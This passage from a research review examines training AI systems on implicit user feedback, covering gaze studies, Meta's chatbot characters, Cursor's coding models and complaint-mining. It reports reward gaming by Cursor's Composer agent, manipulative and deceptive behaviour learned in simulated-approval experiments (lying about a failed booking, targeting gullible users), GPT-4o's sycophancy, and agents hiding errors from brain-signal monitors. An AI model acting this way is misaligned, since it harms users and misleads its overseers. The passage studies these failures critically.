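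In IFLLM, by contrast, workers tended to spend more time on answers they liked. Both findings can be true. Suppose someone reads all 100 words of a good answer at 0.5 seconds per word. She then reads a confusing, bad answer at 0.6 seconds per word and gives up after 60 words. She has spent 50 seconds on the good answer and 36 on the bad one, but read the bad one more slowly. An agent that treated all slow reading as approval would wrongly infer that she liked the bad answer.

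The difference in time per word was also small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the differences within pairs follow a bell curve, guessing that the more slowly read answer is the worse one would be right about 58% of the time.

The "worse" labels here came from the volunteers who originally ranked the answers for OASST1, a public collection of conversations. The 24 readers' own choices matched those labels in only 58% of trials, so the experiment shows how people read answers that others ranked lower, and is weaker evidence of how a reader's gaze reflects her own preference.

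This disagreement is a good reason to record readers. If people often disagree about which answer is better, a model that sees only the text can't predict one person's choice very well, but that person's behaviour might reveal their preference.

De Langis and colleagues studied readers' own choices, using a mouse instead of an eye tracker. They blurred the text so that 300 online annotators had to move the cursor over it to read it. Three annotators judged each of 1,000 pairs of answers. Annotators went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%. They skipped more words in rejected answers, especially near the end, which supports IFLLM's finding that how far someone reads is informative. But the blur made every mouse movement part of reading, so the study can't show how informative mouse movements are when people can read without them.

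### Gaze that no reader produced

Eye-tracking is expensive, so some researchers have a model predict gaze from the text. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, introduced a system called GazeReward that works as follows:

1. A model trained on recordings of people reading ordinary text predicts how long a reader would look at each word of a question and answer.
2. A small neural network converts these times into the same format that the reward model uses for words.
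3. The reward model receives the text and the predicted gaze together, and trains on comparisons in the usual way.

On pairs from OASST1, accuracy rose from about 66% to between 70% and 72% in the best version for each of three base models. On HelpSteer2, another dataset, it rose from 53–55% to 59–62%. The paper's claimed gains of "over 10%" are relative to the starting accuracy, and the largest gain on these two datasets is about 9 percentage points. On a third test, RewardBench, one model gained about 19 points, but it started at 41%, worse than guessing.

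GazeReward uses gaze predicted from the text alone, so its gaze data can't contain any information about what a particular person thought of an answer. The predictions could still help a reward model that has only a few thousand training examples, by indicating which words tend to hold readers' attention. That would make GazeReward a useful way to process text, but it isn't learning from implicit feedback in the sense used here. The OASST-ETC experiment suggests that predicted gaze is a weak substitute for recorded gaze. In the pairs where all three readers had judged both answers, recorded gaze differed between better and worse answers, but predicted gaze did not differ significantly.

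*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later improved the method. People reading English take in letters on both sides of the point they are looking at, and further to the right than to the left. The new method therefore spreads each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours, and learns during training how far to spread it in each direction. In the version that helped most, accuracy on OASST1 rose from 68–69% to about 75%, averaged over six runs. It rose by only about 2 points in the other version. The method still uses predicted gaze, so the objection about individual readers applies here too.

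### Choosing between two images

Gaze is easier to interpret when the options are large and far apart. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people a written prompt with two AI-generated images side by side. Each person made 60 choices by pressing an arrow key, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 250 times a second.

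For most of each trial, people divided their gaze about equally between the images. In the last second before the key press, it shifted towards the image they were about to choose, and by the end they were looking at that image about 80% of the time. A program that used only the last place someone looked predicted the choice correctly 76% of the time. A program that used the rest of the trial, without that last look, was right 68% of the time. The researchers tested it on people whose data it had not trained on, so this is stronger evidence than IFLLM's that such signals work for new users.

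The 76% isn't very useful for a product because it comes from the last look before a decision, when the person has nearly decided and is about to press a key that shows their choice with certainty. Without the key press, the program wouldn't know which look was the last. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that it may be "premature" to train reward models on gaze alone.

They suggest using gaze to estimate how confident people are in their stated choices. People who were unsure switched between the images 0.38 times a second, compared with 0.31 for those who were highly confident. A program using the number of switches could tell high confidence from medium or low confidence 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "not high". De Langis and colleagues found a similar pattern in text, where annotators who went back and forth between two answers were more likely to disagree with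 each other.

Engineers could then give hesitant choices less weight in training. This would add the measure of confidence that Chang and colleagues think their workers' stated preferences lacked, though neither team has tried it. As with brain signals, estimating confidence from gaze would have to work better than asking people how sure they are, which took one more key press in the image experiment.

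## What products in use have learned from user behaviour

People who read AI answers in an experiment usually know they will have to judge them, whereas people using a product mostly want to get something done. Product users' behaviour is therefore closer to pure implicit feedback. Companies can also check whether learning from this behaviour worked by running an A/B test, where they give randomly chosen users a new version of the product and compare their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one.

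### How Meta trained its chatbot characters

The most detailed account is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company trained the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions of the underlying language model between January 2024 and April 2025, and launched the characters publicly in July 2024, after version 7.

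The researchers tried several kinds of user reaction as feedback. For each kind, they trained a classifier to predict from the conversation and the chatbot's answer whether the user would react that way.

| Signal | Type of feedback | How Meta used it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators' choices between two answers | Explicit | Main source of reward |
| User continues within ten minutes | Behavioural trace | Helped to select training examples |
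| User reacts with a thumbs up | Explicit | Helped to select training examples |
| User reacts with a heart or thumbs down, or writes feedback | Explicit | Tried but not kept |

To select training examples, the researchers took messages from real conversations, had a model write several answers to each, and scored the answers. The score came mainly from a reward model trained on the annotators' choices and partly from the "continue" and "thumbs up" classifiers. If the best answer scored above a threshold, the chatbot learned to imitate it. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the researchers used the reward model but not the two classifiers.

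In a small study, both classifiers had largely agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions of the chatbot were better. Nie and colleagues still considered them unsafe to use as rewards, for four reasons:

- Users often skip the thumbs up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, and give it to the final answer instead. A chatbot rewarded for thumbs up would learn to write long answers and ask fewer questions.
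- Users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. The classifier therefore favours flattery, a problem OpenAI also found in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can make good predictions by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the answer.
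- The classifiers put too much weight on how happy the user already seemed earlier in the conversation.

The problems with clarifying questions and goodbyes concern the thumbs up, which is explicit feedback. The other two problems probably also affect the "continue" classifier, since someone absorbed in a role-play will often carry on after a poor reply. The original theory of interaction-grounded learning assumes that context has no such effects.

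### The A/B tests and the failure of version 12

Meta measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged with the characters, and depth is the total engagement per user among those who engaged at least once. Each test lasted a week. The table gives the change in engagement relative to the version then in use, and a win rate, which is how often the annotators' reward model scored the new version's answer higher than the old one's. Meta calculated win rates on prompts from ordinary users and on prompts from internal testers.

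| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' prompts | Win rate, testers' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

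Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but by their figures it was six, because version 8 had slightly lower breadth. Some of the smaller changes could also be due to chance. The gains for versions 11 and 14 are well outside the margin of error, which was at most 4 percentage points for depth and 2.4 for breadth.

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on users' prompts, at 70.7%, but people engaged with it less deeply than with version 11. The researchers attribute this to reward overfitting, in which training pushed the chatbot towards unusual answers that the reward model had seen little of and scored too highly. The drop in depth was small, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5.6% to −0.2%, but the win rate had given reason to expect a large gain.

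Afterwards the researchers adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The evidence for that limit is thin. Version 11 had already exceeded it and made one of the largest gains in depth. The researchers say that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% (64.0% on a second reward model, which compares the two answers directly) and made the largest gain in breadth. The gap between the two win rates seems like a better warning sign, and the researchers now watch it too. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. But there has been only one clear failure, so nobody can say how large a gap is dangerous.

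The link between this failure and user behaviour is unclear. Nie and colleagues cite version 12 as a reason for not training directly on user signals, but they don't say whether version 12 had been trained that way.

The tests also cannot show how much the "continue" classifier contributed to the gains, because each compared whole versions that differed in many ways. Version 9, for example, let users ask for images, and a separate test found that this feature alone raised breadth by 1.7%. No reported test compares a chatbot trained with the classifier to one trained without it.

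Better evidence supports using recent conversations, even without the reactions in them. Training the same model on prompts from users of the latest version, rather than earlier versions, raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. The annotators' choices also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on choices up to September 2024 predicted only 50–51% of their choices in later live chats, which is no better than guessing.

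### Whether more engagement means better alignment

The A/B tests show that Meta increased engagement, which was its stated goal, but not that the characters became better aligned with the people using them. As in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, deeper engagement could mean that the characters had become more valuable or merely more tempting.

Breadth is slightly better evidence, since someone who comes back on more days presumably expects to get something out of it. But people also open apps out of habit, and a week is probably too short for many of them to regret it. These characters are meant to entertain, so engagement is partly a sign that they work, but a user can also be entertained for longer than she wanted to be. Nie and colleagues report no survey of whether users were glad of the extra time.

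The researchers do report an improvement that is closer to preference alignment. In mildly adversarial test chats, the share of answers that broke instructions from the character's creator fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. The researchers credit their annotators, who flagged and rewrote such answers. Most of the improvement also came before the public launch, when there were few ordinary users to learn from. The clearest gain in alignment therefore came from explicit feedback.

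### Coding assistants trained on what developers accept

Programmers' behaviour is easier to interpret because they are usually trying to produce something. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts what the programmer will do next and shows it as a suggestion. She can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key or ignore it by typing something else. Pressing the key counts here as a behavioural trace because she does it to insert the code, not to teach the model.

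Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trained the model on these choices. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability $p$ of being accepted, its expected reward is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

Under a simplified version of its reward, Cursor's Tab model does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length. The training method requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor released updates throughout the day. Each round of deployment and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day.

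The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. For example, if they had previously accepted 30 suggestions out of 100 and rejected 70, they would now see 79, accept 30 and reject 49. This looks like an improvement for users, although Jain doesn't say whether the comparison was a randomised test.

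The designers chose the numbers 0.75 and −0.25, which imply that one useful suggestion makes up for three distracting ones. Acceptance data doesn't measure whether programmers would agree.

Acceptance rate can also be a misleading measure. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. For example, an assistant that offered only closing brackets might have a high acceptance rate but save almost no work. GitHub now also measures how many of the accepted characters remain in the code. A later model raised this by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, but it also responded with 35% less delay, so better suggestions may not account for all of the gain.

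### A coding agent that learns every few hours

Cursor has since applied its method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the approach. Coding agents usually train in simulations, where it is easy to imitate the computer but hard to imitate the person giving instructions. Cursor instead collects real users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model, and runs automated tests before releasing the result. A full cycle takes about five hours.

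In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, and the speed alone may have reduced complaints.

These gains are small, but they are better evidence of preference alignment than Meta's. A programmer who keeps an edit has often run the code and had time to change her mind, so keeping it is some evidence of her considered preference. That evidence is still imperfect, because an edit with a security flaw may stay in the code for years if nobody notices the flaw.

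Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor's engineers originally discarded any example in which it issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward didn't discourage excessive ones, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until the engineers changed the reward.

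Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because people trying to get work done will notice them. This seems right for an agent that stops writing code, but it is less reassuring about tricks that users like or can't detect. The post also says that a higher reward means a better model only if the reward captures what users want.

### What a live test can show that a laboratory can't, and the reverse

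A live A/B test can show that a change affects ordinary users even if nobody predicted it. Version 12 of Meta's chatbot scored higher than its predecessor on the reward model, at least on users' prompts, but people engaged with it less in the live test. Because users were assigned at random, the difference can't be explained by the new version attracting different people. Companies can also include enough users to detect effects of around 1%, whereas most laboratory experiments with faces or brain signals had fewer than 50 participants. Live tests also measure people under normal conditions of use, when they are busy, distracted and spending their own time.

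A live test can't show whether a reaction reflects the hidden reward, because the company doesn't know what that reward is. The EMPATHIC researchers could check this because they had set the taxi's payoffs themselves. Cursor can measure whether programmers keep more edits, but it needs other information to find out whether those edits were good.

Laboratory researchers can also record faces or brain activity, which most products don't, and can change one thing at a time. Companies could change one thing at a time too, but Cursor's test changed Composer's speed along with its behaviour, and Meta's tests often changed several features together. A live test of a bad version also affects real customers, and Meta typically gave a new version to 10% of its traffic.

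GitHub uses both approaches. It first checks automatically whether a model's code builds and passes tests. Another AI model then rates the suggestions, and after that GitHub's own developers try the model and comment on it. GitHub runs an A/B test only after these steps. A useful addition would be to ask a random sample of users in each group, perhaps a week later, whether the product had done what they wanted. None of the three companies reports doing this.

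### Users who don't react

Most answers get no reaction, and developers have to decide what that means. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open-source version of Cursor's method, treats a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. This is reasonable if she has typed something else, but she may still have been reading the suggestion or answering the phone.

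The same assumption causes more trouble with chatbots. Suppose a user likes 60% of a chatbot's factual answers and 60% of its casual replies, but often copies a good factual answer into a document and rarely copies a joke.

| | Factual questions | Casual chat |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer | 60% | 60% |
| Copies an answer she likes | 50% | 5% |
| Copies an answer, overall | 30% | 3% |
| Liked the answer, given that she didn't copy it | 43% | 59% |

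A reward model that treated every uncopied answer as bad would rate the factual answers ten times as good. Developers who used it would train their chatbots to make every answer more like the ones people copy.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called ImplicitRM. It assumes that a user copies an answer only if she likes it and is in a situation where she would act on that. These two conditions give four possible cases. A copied answer must be one where both conditions hold, but an uncopied answer could belong to any of the other three.

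ImplicitRM trains two small neural networks on top of a language model. For each answer, one estimates the probability $p$ that the user likes it, and the other estimates the probability $t$ that she is inclined to act. If she didn't copy the answer, the probability that she liked it anyway is

$$\frac{p(1 - t)}{1 - pt}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $t = 0.5$, this gives the 43% in the table. The program treats the uncopied answer as 43% liked and 57% disliked, updates both networks, and repeats the calculation with the new estimates.

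Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased training objective, meaning that on average it equals the one they would use if they could see every user's true preferences. But the proof assumes that the probabilities of the four cases have been estimated correctly, which is difficult. The logs show only how often people copy, which is the product $pt$. A user who copies 30% of answers might like 60% of them and copy half of those, or like 30% and copy every one. More logs of the same kind can't distinguish these two possibilities. The networks might still estimate the probabilities correctly if preferences and habits depend on different features of a conversation, but developers would need some explicit ratings to check.

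The experiments don't resolve this, because the reactions were simulated. The researchers took three public datasets with explicit ratings, hid some of the positive ones according to a rule, and tested whether ImplicitRM could recover them. They report that it learned accurate reward models. Real users may not follow the rule, and they sometimes copy answers they dislike, for instance to show a colleague what the chatbot got wrong.

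### Learning from complaints in conversation logs

Silence is less of a problem if developers learn only from users who say that something is wrong. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, had GPT-4 search 148,715 public ChatGPT conversations for signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. It found dissatisfaction in about 9% of conversations and satisfaction in about 4%. (The higher shares that Wang and colleagues give in *DRIFT* come from a count of 88,920 unique conversations in the resulting dataset.)

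GPT-4's labels matched those of human experts moderately well. On Cohen's kappa, a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Shi and colleagues then turned the complaints into training pairs:

1. GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want, such as more precise answers.
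2. It wrote a new answer with that summary as an instruction.
3. The new answer became the preferred one, and the answer that drew the complaint became the rejected one.

This produced 20,281 pairs. In a sample of 500, GPT-4 judged the new answer better in over 70% of cases when it could see the summary of the user's wishes. Without the summary, it often chose answers that ignored those wishes. The users never saw the new answers. GPT-4 had also found the complaints and written both the summaries and the new answers, so if it misread a user, the error could carry through every stage.

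*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tests more directly whether complaints help. The researchers trained two small language models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate answers by GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. In one condition, GPT-4o-mini answered randomly selected user messages. In another, it answered messages where users had complained about the original chatbot's answer, but it didn't see the complaints. In a third, it answered the same kind of message and did see the complaints. The table gives the results for conversations from WildChat, which WildFeedback also uses. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users.

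| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random messages | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Messages that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Messages with the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Mistral improved greatly in every condition, so most of its gain came from imitating a stronger model. Including complaints rather than random messages helped both models on MT-Bench and hurt both on WildBench. The researchers suggest that users already state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes instead of following instructions. For example, if one user complains that an answer was too short, the model learns to write a longer answer when the user hasn't asked for one.

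*DRIFT* (Wang et al.) trains a model with DPO on pairs of answers. In each pair, the rejected answer is one that a user complained about, and the preferred answer is a new one that the model wrote after seeing the complaint. The paper reports that after two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers with those of a reference model, rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but only from 39.7% to 42.7% after a correction for the judge's preference for long answers.

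A rival method, SPIN, used answers that had satisfied users instead, treating them as preferred and the model's own answers as rejected. The same model's WildBench score fell to 37.9. The difference between the methods may not mean that complaints are more informative than praise, because the logged answers came from older versions of ChatGPT and the model in training may often have written better ones. *DRIFT* moved the model away from the old answers while SPIN moved it towards them, which could explain much of the difference even if the users' reactions carried no information. Rejecting old answers chosen at random would test this, but the comparison doesn't include that condition.

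Another problem with praise is that users sometimes give it to a chatbot for going along with harmful requests. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found many attempts at jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules) among the messages that had led to praise in the LMSYS collection. A chatbot trained to earn that praise would learn to comply with such requests. Shi and colleagues anticipated something similar and added an instruction that every new answer should be safe, whatever the user had seemed to prefer.

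## What happens when a system is trained to earn good reactions

Users who praise a chatbot for breaking its safety rules are mainly a problem if the chatbot's training rewards praise. An agent can treat good reactions as evidence about the hidden reward and do what it infers the person wants, or it can make good reactions its goal and do whatever produces the most of them.

### Two objectives that can disagree

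If reactions are evidence, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected hidden reward, given the record $D$ of its past actions and people's reactions to them:

$$a_{\text{evidence}} = \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[R^{\mathcal{H}}(a) \mid D\big]$$

If good reactions are the goal, it chooses the action that it expects to get the best reaction:

$$a_{\text{goal}} = \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(y) \mid a, D\big]$$

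Here $y$ is the reaction that will follow the action, and the reaction mapping $\phi$ turns it into a score. The agent in the EMPATHIC taxi experiment had the evidence objective, since it used facial reactions only to estimate each object's value, and a nod added nothing to its reward. The simulated robot arm of Kim, Shin and Lee was closer to the goal objective, since its reward included the decoder's estimate that the person had not seen an error.

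The two objectives agree when people react only to how good an action was. Suppose that every action earns a hidden reward of 1 or 0. The expected score after action $a$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(y) \mid a] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(y) \mid r = 0] + \Delta\phi \, P(r = 1 \mid a)$$

where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference in average score between good and bad outcomes, as in interaction-grounded learning. Only the last factor depends on the action, so if $\Delta\phi$ is positive, the action that gets the best reactions is also the one most likely to be good. The equation fails if an action can produce a smile without being any good.

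For example, suppose a user regularly shows a chatbot her household budget, which often contains mistakes. The chatbot has praised the budget ten times and corrected it ten times, and she smiled at eight of the compliments and four of the corrections. A chatbot trained to earn good reactions will praise the next budget, even if it has mistakes.

A chatbot with the evidence objective also needs a model of how she reacts. Suppose she smiles at 80% of compliments whether or not they are useful to her. She smiles at 40% of corrections if she generally values them on reflection, and at 10% if she doesn't. The chatbot starts out 50% confident that compliments are useful to her and 50% confident that corrections are. She smiles at compliments equally often either way, so her smiles don't change its confidence that compliments are useful. If she smiles at four of ten corrections, that result is about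 22 times as likely if she values corrections, so its confidence that they are useful rises to 96%. The chatbot therefore corrects her next budget, even though she probably won't smile.

### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiley faces

Two researchers argued about this long before modern chatbots. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expected people to build machines much more intelligent than themselves within about a century. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), he proposed giving them love for humans instead of laws to obey. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness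 might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, so he suggested a mother's concern for each of her children as a better model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the plan would be fatal. In May 2003 he wrote on a mailing list that a machine could satisfy this reward with a euphoric drug, or with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. He expected the machine to seem to work well until it was powerful enough to replace people. Hibbard replied on 30 May 2003 that an intelligent machine would learn what makes people happy in the long term, such as family life, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that this had never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

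Yudkowsky repeated the objection in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), where he asked whether such a machine would cover the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. He had circulated a draft in 2006, and that year Hibbard objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that the scenario contradicts itself, because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to distinguish a smiley face from a human one.

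In an email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky answers that an AI can distinguish two things without classifying them as people would wish. Suppose an AI has learned from pictures of smiling people, labelled as positive, and pictures of dogs, cats and boats, labelled as negative. It can see that a smiley face differs from a person and still count both as positive, because the examples are compatible with classifying the smiley face either way. This seems right, and Hibbard's own reply supports it by describing reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means. An AI could therefore be brilliant at planning while its reward still comes from a crude smile detector.

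Hibbard had also changed his design. In a 2004 paper, which he quoted in an email on 5 June 2006, the machine keeps learning to recognise human happiness and gets a reward when people agree with its judgments. It then learns to produce what it currently recognises as happiness. This could fix a detector that had learned from too few examples. On 15 June, Hibbard argued that such a machine would classify things roughly as people do, and people agree that a smiley face isn't human. Yudkowsky objected that a machine could also fake agreement, for instance with tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" He had written in an earlier email that correcting a very powerful machine would be too late, because the smiley faces would far outnumber people's frowns.

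Hibbard was probably right that a capable machine could learn where people draw the line between a face and a picture of one. But that wouldn't stop it from drugging people to make them smile, since both the people and their smiles would be real. Hibbard cares about his wife, so he wouldn't drug her, and he treats her voice as evidence of how she is doing. A machine rewarded for the sound of happiness would have a motive to drug people that he lacks. His later emails base the reward on long-term happiness, which is closer to the evidence objective.

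In a commentary published with Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Colin Allen objects that the argument jumps to superhuman intelligence without explaining how a machine would reach it. The objection is fair, but a chatbot can flatter people without superhuman intelligence.

### If the reaction mapping is wrong

An agent with the evidence objective can still go wrong if its reaction mapping is imperfect. Suppose the budgeting chatbot's mapping assumes that people smile at 60% of useful replies and 30% of useless ones, for compliments and corrections alike. From the same twenty reactions, it would conclude that compliments are almost certainly useful (99%) and that corrections probably aren't (36%). It would then praise the next budget, just as a chatbot with the goal objective would. Further smiles at compliments would make it more confident that compliments are useful.

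A mapping that ignores what the agent did, as EMPATHIC's does, can't discount a smile that the agent got by flattery. This was harmless in the taxi task because the taxi couldn't flatter anyone, but it would matter for a chatbot.

Even random errors matter more as an agent considers more options. Suppose a chatbot estimates the value of 1,000 possible replies, and the true values and the errors in the estimates both follow bell curves centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the reply that looks best will have an estimated value of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. That is half the estimate, but still much better than the average of 0 from choosing at random. Errors are more dangerous if they are largest for unusual replies. Nie and colleagues explain the failure of version 12 of Meta's chatbot this way.

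The evidence objective therefore doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's objection by itself, but it does give the agent a reason to check its mapping. If the agent is unsure what her smiles at compliments mean, it can ask her or look at whether she stays within her budget. An agent with the goal objective gains nothing from finding out unless that leads to more smiles.

Engineers often turn evidence into a goal. RLHF, for example, trains the language model to maximise the reward model's estimate as if that estimate were exact.

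### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), researchers tested what happens when approval is the goal. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose developers had already given it safety training, and proceeded as follows:

1. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate the starting points for about 128,000 conversations.
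2. The model in training replied, and another language model played the user and rated the replies.
3. The researchers selected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They trained on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which resembles DPO but needs only a good or bad label for each answer, not a pair of answers.
4. They repeated the process with the updated model until ratings stopped improving.

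They did this in four settings where they expected trouble, using conversations of one or two exchanges.

| Setting | What earned better ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a user's wish to take drugs, steal or be violent | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim success, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
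| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and having a good experience | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had shown almost none outside the advice setting. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

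The researchers also tested a case where most users reward good advice. In the therapy setting, they made only some of the simulated users respond well to harmful encouragement, and described those users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from the context and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the users weren't described as gullible.

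Such targeting is hard to detect. If a chatbot behaves badly with 2% of users, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no bad ones. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and one trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible. Reading the model's reasoning may not help much either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

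All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the ratings so that harmful behaviour would be rewarded. The experiment therefore shows that simple training can teach a model to find and exploit susceptible users, but not how many such users a real product has. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the users in the advice setting were unrealistic. They cite evidence from real people in a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led language models to mislead the people who evaluated their answers.

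### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of this happened to real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

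The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the thumbs score is multiplied by a weight of 0.2 and added to the main score, the honest answer gets 0.86 and the flattering one gets 0.76. With a weight of 0.5, the honest answer gets 0.95 and the flattering one gets 1.00.

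It isn't certain that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that other changes in the update, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but automated tests looked good and users in a small A/B test liked the new version. The company had no test for sycophancy, and it gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' concerns. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used, so a model that had learned to earn undeserved approval would have passed. Testing a model on the reaction it has learned to produce is therefore a poor safeguard.

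### From thumbs to unspoken reactions

Williams and colleagues' simulated users and the ChatGPT users all rated answers deliberately, so both cases involve explicit feedback. The lesson could be different for implicit feedback, such as when people frown, look away or stop reading.

In some ways, unspoken reactions are probably easier to exploit, because people have less control over a smile than over a thumbs-up. An agent trained on brain signals with the reward $1 - p$ would do well by hiding its errors, since unnoticed errors produce no ErrP. The model that lied about a failed booking would have earned almost the maximum reward even with a perfect decoder. A camera could also help an agent work out which users are easily influenced.

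Reading everyone's reactions would include the many users who never rate anything, and most of them may react sensibly. But the results with 2% of users suggest that this wouldn't protect the susceptible ones if the agent can tell them apart from the rest. For now, noise offers some protection because an agent has little to exploit when a program can barely read a stranger's face, but that protection would disappear as the programs improved.

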